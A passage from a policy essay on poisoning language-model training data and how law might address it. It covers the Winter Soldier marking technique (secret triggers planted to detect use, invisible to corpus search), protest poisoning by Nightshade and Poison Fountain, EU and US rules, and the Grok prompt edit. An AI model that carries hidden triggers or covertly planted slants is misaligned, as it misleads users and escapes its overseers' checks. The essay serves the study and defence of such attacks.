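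Access would have to come much sooner than it does in copyright suits. The Times waited about ten months for its first inspection and was still waiting for a ruling almost three years after it sued. A copyright owner can collect damages after that long, but a poisoned model does its harm while people are using it. The best time to inspect the training data is before release, when the developer can still remove the poisoned documents and retrain. Developers would also have to preserve the data and logs from the start. The duty to preserve evidence for a lawsuit normally begins only when the suit is filed or seems likely.

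Some secrecy is reasonable, because a corpus can contain personal information and trade secrets, and an attacker could learn from seeing which poison had survived. But an investigator who finds a poisoned page must be able to tell other developers who may have collected the same page. Software security has a workable model, in which researchers report a flaw privately to the affected companies and publish it after the companies have had time to fix it. Inspections of training data could remain confidential if the rules allowed investigators to make this kind of report.

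### Marking data to prove that a model used it

A publisher that cannot get access to a developer's training data could mark its own data in advance and look for the mark in the finished model. *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) showed how this could work for language models. In its scenario, Alice owns a dataset and suspects Bob of training on it. She chooses a secret prompt and a secret response, both meaningless strings of tokens, and adds texts to her dataset that teach a model to answer the prompt with the response. The secret itself appears nowhere in the data. Alice optimises the added texts so that training on them shifts a model's weights in much the same direction as training on the secret would.

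Alice then gives Bob's model the secret prompt and checks whether each token of her response is among the model's ℓ most likely predictions. She drew the response at random from a vocabulary of V tokens. If Bob never used her data, each token therefore has a probability of ℓ/V of being in that group, whatever the model predicts. For a response of n tokens, of which t are in the group, the p-value is

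p = Σ C(n, k) × (ℓ/V)^k × (1 − ℓ/V)^(n−k), summed from k = t to n

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k tokens out of n. This is the probability of a match at least as good as Alice's if Bob's model had not trained on her data. With V = 49,136 and ℓ = 20, each token has a chance of about 0.04 per cent. Three matches out of 20 would give p ≈ 8 × 10⁻⁸, or about one in 13 million.

In one experiment, the researchers used four secrets, each with a one-token response, and the added texts made up 0.003 per cent of the training data. They reached p-values as low as 10⁻¹⁴ in a model with 360 million parameters, which is about what four matches out of four would give. With longer responses and added texts making up less than 0.005 per cent of the data, the p-value fell below 10⁻⁵⁵. They trained their largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, on 10 billion tokens, so 0.005 per cent would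 be 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. Scores on common benchmarks did not change significantly.

Such tiny p-values rule out luck but not cheating by Alice. She could feed a random prompt to Bob's finished model, note its top predictions and claim them as her secret response. A court would want proof that she had chosen the secret before Bob trained the model, such as a hash of it that she had published or given to a third party. Bob might also have received her text through another company's dataset without knowing it was hers.

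Practical difficulties remain too. Bouaziz and colleagues assume that Alice knows the design of Bob's model and how it divides text into tokens, and that she can see its most likely predictions. Optimised texts are unlikely to read like ordinary prose, so a quality filter might discard them. A developer that used a language model to rewrite the web pages it collected would probably destroy the mark.

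The technique is a form of poisoning, and Bouaziz and colleagues call it that. Alice's secret prompt is a trigger, her response is a planted behaviour, and the model otherwise behaves normally. She uses it to protect her work and her response harms nobody, but an attacker could choose a harmful one. Searching the corpus for the trigger would have exposed the poison in Souly and colleagues' experiments, but it would find nothing in Alice's case.

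If many publishers marked their data, tests for backdoors might find the marks. Publishers could register their secrets with a trusted body so that testers could tell a known mark from an attack. Marks could also help trace poison. If a forum added a new mark each month, it could later show roughly when a developer had collected its pages, and so whether the model could have trained on a planted comment.

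### Poisoning as protest

Some creators want to spoil training data instead of marking it. Nightshade, a free tool from University of Chicago researchers, alters an image so that it looks almost the same to a person but teaches an image generator something false about its subject. Its developers want to make training on unlicensed images so expensive that AI companies will prefer to pay artists. They reported that fewer than 100 altered images could corrupt the images Stable Diffusion XL generated of a chosen subject.

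Poison Fountain, a project that appeared in January 2026, has a more hostile aim. Its anonymous organisers regard machine intelligence as a threat to humanity and want to damage it. They ask website owners to add links that lead AI crawlers to corrupted material, reportedly including code with subtle errors. It is not known whether this has harmed any model.

General damage of that kind is much harder to achieve than a backdoor, because it depends on the share of the corpus that is poisoned. In a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, poisoning 0.1 per cent would take 10 million pages of 1,000 tokens each. That share did not lower the benchmark scores of Hu and colleagues' models, but their poison was not designed to lower them. A narrower effect, such as making one particular programming error, might need far fewer pages.

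Artists are generally free to alter their own pictures and post them on their own sites. But the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to knowingly transmit information and thereby intentionally damage a protected computer without authorisation. A developer could argue that a corrupted model counts as damage. The artist could reply that she sent nothing, because the developer's crawler took the picture without her permission. Courts do not seem to have decided this. Someone who posts poisoned data on other people's websites has a weaker defence and may also be breaking those sites' rules.

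Nightshade can reasonably be called a form of protest, because the artist changes only her own work and a developer can avoid the harm by not using it or by paying for it. Many artists also feel they have no other leverage while the courts decide. Developers can answer that they consider training lawful, that some judges have agreed, and that a crawler cannot detect which images have hidden alterations.

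The case for Poison Fountain is weaker because it could harm people who took nothing. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* accepts that artists' frustration is justified but warns that specialised systems in hospitals and banks may be more exposed than the big chatbots, since they often have narrower data and fewer checks. Poison Fountain's supporters might say that this is a reason not to use such systems, but a patient who receives the wrong advice has usually had no say in whether they are used. Poisoning also differs from traditional civil disobedience, which happens in the open, because it works only if the developer fails to notice it.

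A developer's filter has to treat all of this material alike, because a page of faulty code doesn't show whether an activist or a foreign government wrote it. Activists are easier to deal with in one respect, because they have to publicise their methods to recruit website owners. A developer can read the same instructions and look for pages that follow them.

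## Content moderation and the question of who judges the output

Social media companies also have to deal with posts that do not show who wrote them or why. They can judge the content of a post, the conduct of the accounts that spread it, or the actor behind the accounts, a division that the disinformation researcher Camille François set out in 2019. A rule against hate speech applies to content, a rule against running 500 accounts under false names applies to conduct, and a ban on a sanctioned broadcaster applies to the actor. Whoever writes a standard against poisoning has to make the same choice. If the standard applies to content, somebody has to decide which opinions a chatbot may express.

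### How platforms came to judge conduct

Before the 2016 US election, staff of the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company, posed as Americans on Facebook. In May 2016, one of their pages called a rally in Houston against Islam, and another called a rally in defence of Islam at the same place and time. Fact-checkers could have done little about either page, because much of what such pages posted was opinion. The evidence against the pages was that the same people ran both under false identities.

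Facebook named this "coordinated inauthentic behaviour". In 2018, its head of cybersecurity policy, Nathaniel Gleicher, described it as groups of pages or people working together to mislead others about who they are or what they are doing. Investigators look for accounts that share devices, post the same text within seconds of each other, or claim to be in one country while operating from another. When investigators find a network, they remove its accounts and all their posts, including any that are true. In 2022, Facebook's parent company, Meta, applied the rule to a network it linked to people associated with the US military, which suggests that the rule can work whichever side the posts support.

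Platforms still need judgement to apply the rule. A campaign group that asks 10,000 members to post the same message is coordinating them, and a platform has to decide whether the members are genuine. The legal scholar Evelyn Douek complained in 2020 that the term was ill-defined and that outsiders could not check how platforms applied it.

### The Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms and search engines, adds duties for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires their providers to assess "systemic risks" every year, and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. These include illegal content and harm to elections, public health, minors and fundamental rights. Providers must also analyse whether intentional manipulation of the service, including inauthentic use, contributes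 to the risks. Article 35 requires them to reduce the risks, and Article 37 requires a yearly audit by an outside firm.

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). The designation brings extra duties, which apply by January 2027. According to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*, ChatGPT is the first AI chatbot to receive this status, and breaches can cost a company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue.

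Lawyers had argued over whether a chatbot could count as a search engine. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argued that it could, even though it writes answers instead of returning links. The definition, which Pinsent Masons quotes, supports that argument because it covers services that return results "in any format". But it also requires a service to let users search, in principle, all websites, and ChatGPT often answers without searching. The Commission dealt with this by calling ChatGPT a "hybrid service".

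ChatGPT's designation under the DSA clearly covers live search, to which audits have traced some of the Pravda network's claims. It is less clear whether the designation also covers claims that a model learned in training. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that OpenAI's 159.1 million monthly search users in the EU are only part of ChatGPT's audience there. They argue that the chat function may be a "related system", which Article 34 would require OpenAI to assess, and that the assessment can extend to training data either way. Even if the designation covers only search, a language model summarizes the results, so poison in its weights could affect the summary.

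If that view prevails, OpenAI would have to consider whether outsiders are manipulating its service. Flooding the web with text for a chatbot to repeat fits the wording of that duty reasonably well, though legislators probably had fake accounts in mind when they wrote it. Article 34 does not say how to look for such manipulation, so OpenAI could write a careful risk assessment without searching its training data, and an auditor might accept it.

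Researchers could do some of the checking. Article 40(4) lets vetted researchers request internal data to study systemic risks, and Vermeulen and Lemoine report that the non-profit AlgorithmWatch is already using this provision to study how Google's AI summaries affect news sites. A team might ask OpenAI for the pages in its corpus that mention an election. OpenAI could seek to change the request if it would expose trade secrets or security weaknesses, and a list of training documents might well expose both. Article 40(12) opens publicly accessible data to a wider group of researchers, including those at non-profits, but this helps less with chatbots than with social networks because most chatbot conversations are private.

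The DSA would pose little threat to Tarrow, the imaginary helmet maker. Article 34 lists consumer protection among the rights it covers, but one company's helmets are unlikely to count as a systemic risk. A covert campaign to change a chatbot's answers about a national election would be a much stronger case.

### The American purchasing rules

The US government has taken the narrower route of setting conditions on the models it buys. President Trump's Executive Order 14319, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), directs agencies to buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first requires models to be truthful and to acknowledge uncertainty. The second requires them to be neutral and nonpartisan, and forbids developers to "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's outputs unless the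 user asked for those judgments or can readily see them.

This exception comes close to a test for covertness, because a vendor can comply with the second principle by disclosing its model's system prompt, specifications or evaluations. A slant that the vendor openly describes may therefore be acceptable. A secret political loyalty planted by the developer would break that principle, but poisoning by an outsider would not, because the developer did not intend it. Such poisoning could still break the first principle by making the model state falsehoods.

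The order also judges content. It calls diversity, equity and inclusion a "destructive" ideology and names it as a dogma that models must not favour, though another president could name a different dogma.

The White House budget office explained how to apply the order in OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). Agencies must request four things from every vendor: an acceptable-use policy; a document describing the model, the system or its data; guidance for users; and a way for users to report answers that break the principles. An agency that wants more can ask about:

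- training activities that affect how factual the answers are
- system prompts and content filters
- development outside the United States, and changes made to comply with foreign rules
- the vendor's own tests for bias, with their methods and results
- changes made by a reseller or other intermediary.

None of these items covers whether the vendor searched its training data for planted text. Under the guidance, agencies should also avoid demanding model weights where practicable, which limits white-box tests. The guidance exempts national security systems, though it encourages agencies to apply it to them. It does not require the same checks on models obtained free under an open-source licence. It expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

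Vendors mostly show neutrality through their own tests, which Hickok (2026) criticises as self-evaluation. The guidance gives the example of prompt pairs on political topics. A tester might ask for a speech supporting one party's tax plan and then for a speech supporting the other's, and rate each from 0 for hostile to 1 for helpful. If aᵢ and bᵢ are the two ratings for pair i, then over N pairs

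slant = (1/N) × Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ)

A general slant would show up clearly in the average, but poison on one issue would barely change it, much as a planted falsehood barely changes a benchmark score. If the poison produced a difference of 0.8 on one of 200 pairs and none on the others, the average difference would be only 0.004.

Testing with prompt pairs can also conflict with truthfulness. A model that argues equally well that vaccines cause autism and that they do not would get a perfect score for neutrality. The tester therefore has to judge content when deciding which questions have two reasonable sides.

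### How the purchasing clause changed in 2026

In 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the US government, drafted a contract clause based on the principles. The March draft required "commercial efforts" to comply, while the June draft required contractors to ensure compliance (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*). The June draft also listed ways a slant might enter a model, including the selection of training data, fine-tuning and system prompts. This list was the closest the American rules came to naming the routes a poisoner would use, but it concerned the contractor's own choices.

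Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the critics of GSA's draft, and the complaints included its "unbiased AI principles" (Will 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). GSA issued the final version on 28 September, and it took effect on 19 October. According to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, GSA dropped the ban on partisan judgements and now asks for "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure a model that prioritises accuracy and objectivity. Contractors must still supply documents and testing methods related to the principles on request, and the executive order remains in force.

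The final clause lets the government run automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chooses, which is broad enough to include backdoors. Contractors have seven days to report a material change that significantly increases bias or makes answers less truthful. The clause also covers who influenced the model, since contractors must disclose whether they changed it at a foreign government's request, as MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* explains.

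Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, accepts that the government should test for bias. But she told Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, that people could interpret "ideological content" very differently, and that officials could use the phrase to refuse vendors whose models produce output they dislike. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, another rights group, thinks the shorter clause gives officials less room to do this than the drafts did.

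Under the June draft, the government could keep its benchmarks secret unless it cited bias as grounds for action against a contractor. Secrecy helps when testing for backdoors, because a dishonest vendor could train its model to pass a test it had seen. But when testing for ideology, secrecy would prevent vendors and the public from seeing what the government counts as ideological.

### A test for covert, conditional and planted behaviour

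The table compares the main approaches. Its last row describes a possible standard, which no government has adopted.

| Approach | What is judged | Who judges | When | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules on illegal posts | Content | Platforms and courts | After posting | Removal of the post |
| Rules on coordinated inauthentic behaviour | Conduct | Platforms | Once a network is active | Removal of all its accounts |
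| DSA duties | How a company manages risk | The company, its auditor and the Commission | Yearly, and before major new features | Changes to the service, or a fine |
| US purchasing rules | Answers, the developer's choices and foreign influence | The vendor and the buyer | Before and during a contract | Correction, suspension or termination |
| A standard against poisoning | How a behaviour got into the model | The developer and outside inspectors | Ideally before release | Removal of the documents, and retraining |

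Such a standard could ask whether a behaviour is covert, conditional and planted, and leave its truth aside. A behaviour is covert if the developer's published description leaves it out and the model does not reveal it. It is conditional if it depends on something that should make no difference to the task. For a behaviour B and a condition c, a tester can measure

effect of c = P(B, given the prompt with c) − P(B, given the same prompt without c)

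CrowdStrike in effect measured whether DeepSeek writes equally secure code for different clients when it changed only the description of the client and counted flaws in the code. People can agree that a bank in Tibet should get code as secure as anyone else's without taking a position on the region's politics.

None of these properties is suspicious alone. Companies keep some system prompts secret for commercial reasons, a chatbot rightly answers a child differently from an adult, and developers deliberately train models to refuse dangerous requests. The combination is more suspicious, particularly if nobody responsible for the model approved the behaviour.

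The comparison with social media is weakest when it comes to detecting planted content. A platform can see which device an account used and when it posted, but a model's answer carries no such information. If the developer has kept a provenance record, inspectors could search it for signs of coordination, as it is the nearest equivalent to a platform's logs.

A platform can restore a wrongly removed account in minutes, but a developer that finds poisoned data after training may have to retrain the model. The developer therefore has more reason to dispute the evidence.

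### The change to Grok's instructions

In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on the social network X, including a question about a baseball player's pay. xAI said that somebody had bypassed the company's review process and changed Grok's system prompt at about 3.15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May so that it would give a specific response on a political topic.

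No training-data rule would have caught this, because the change did not affect the corpus or the weights. Pre-release testing would have missed it too, since Grok was already in use. Users noticed within hours, mainly because the remarks were so out of place. If the new instruction had only made Grok favor Tarrow when users asked about helmets, it might have gone unnoticed for months.

xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, to stop employees from changing them without review, and to have staff monitor its answers around the clock. These are sensible measures against the kind of edit it described. Signed records of each change would be stronger, because an outside auditor could compare them with the prompt in use. The seven-day notice in GSA's clause would usually arrive too late for an edit like this, although it might help with a quieter one.

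The incident fits a standard based on conduct fairly well, because xAI could call the change unauthorised without settling any question about South Africa. The behaviour was planted and initially undisclosed, but it was hardly conditional, since it appeared under posts on many subjects. A standard that required all three properties would have missed it. Outsiders also had to rely on xAI's own account, and the company did not name the person responsible.

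### When there is no trigger

Belief manipulation is harder to detect, because it has no trigger either and can look like an ordinary opinion. If a chatbot tells everyone that Tarrow makes the safest helmet, a tester who sees only its answers has no condition to vary and can object only by deciding that the answer is wrong. In politics, that gives whoever writes the test a say over which opinions the model may express. An American test that scores agreement with Chinese party talking points has a plausible purpose, but officials in Beijing could build the same test for American ones. Critics can fairly say that detecting poisoning would then become a way of controlling viewpoints.

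The best reply is to judge where the model's answer came from. Suppose inspectors find 10,000 comments praising Tarrow's bicycle helmet, apparently from unconnected cyclists, and trace them to one marketing firm. The developer trains one model with the comments and another without them. If the first recommends Tarrow in 40 per cent of answers and the second in 25 per cent, the comments account for about 15 percentage points of the first model's rate. That finding holds whether or not Tarrow's helmet is the best. The remedy can be neutral too, because the developer can remove the comments and train the model on the remaining data without anyone dictating a new answer.

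Under this approach, the developer would also remove true statements that were planted deceptively, just as platforms remove true posts by fake accounts. The loss should be small where honest sources say the same thing, but it could be serious where dissidents have to write under false names, so a rule should not treat anonymity alone as evidence of deception.

The reply still requires somebody to judge where to look first, because training a second large model for every suspicion would cost too much. An official who investigates only praise for the opposition would be controlling viewpoints even if every finding were correct. Searching the whole corpus for patterns of coordination would reduce this danger, as would letting people with opposing interests nominate subjects. Judging the content remains reasonable for questions with an accepted reference, such as whether Tarrow has recalled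 a helmet.

### Free-speech objections to testing and disclosure

American developers can object that a law compelling tests or reports violates the First Amendment. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court reasoned that a platform expresses itself when it selects and arranges posts, and that a state may not interfere merely to improve the ideological balance. The Court has not decided whether a chatbot's answers count as its developer's speech. If they do, a law requiring neutral answers would probably be unconstitutional.

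A search for poisoned data is easier to defend, because a developer can hardly claim that it meant to express an opinion that a stranger planted without its knowledge. If the developer planted the slant itself, it could keep the slant and disclose it. But a duty to disclose is also compelled speech, which is one of xAI's complaints about California's training-data law.

The wording of a disclosure law could decide whether courts uphold it. In 2024, the Ninth Circuit ruled that California probably could not force platforms to report how they defined and handled hate speech, disinformation and similar categories, because the reports would make companies take positions on controversial subjects. A law that required developers to define "propaganda" would face the same problem. A law could instead require them to report facts, such as how many documents they had searched, with what software,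 and whether outsiders had checked the results. Developers could still object to the cost and to the loss of trade secrets, though confidential reports to a regulator would partly address the concern about trade secrets.

The government has more freedom as a buyer. The executive order says that the federal government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market. But a developer may find it cheaper to sell everyone the same model, and then a rule for federal agencies would also affect what the public reads. The Supreme Court ruled in 2013 that the government may not use funding to control a recipient's speech outside the programme it pays for. Vendors could avoid some of the difficulty by giving agencies a separate system prompt, though this would not remove poison from the weights that both versions share.

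Republicans on the US House Judiciary Committee raised a similar objection to European law, arguing in a 2025 report that the DSA leads to censorship of lawful speech worldwide. The DSA's Article 34 does not make false statements illegal, and it lists freedom of expression among the rights that companies must protect. But a company facing a fine of 6 per cent of its revenue may prefer to suppress a doubtful answer than to defend it. OpenAI would have less reason to suppress such answers if the Commission asked it for evidence of covert planting before expecting it to change one.
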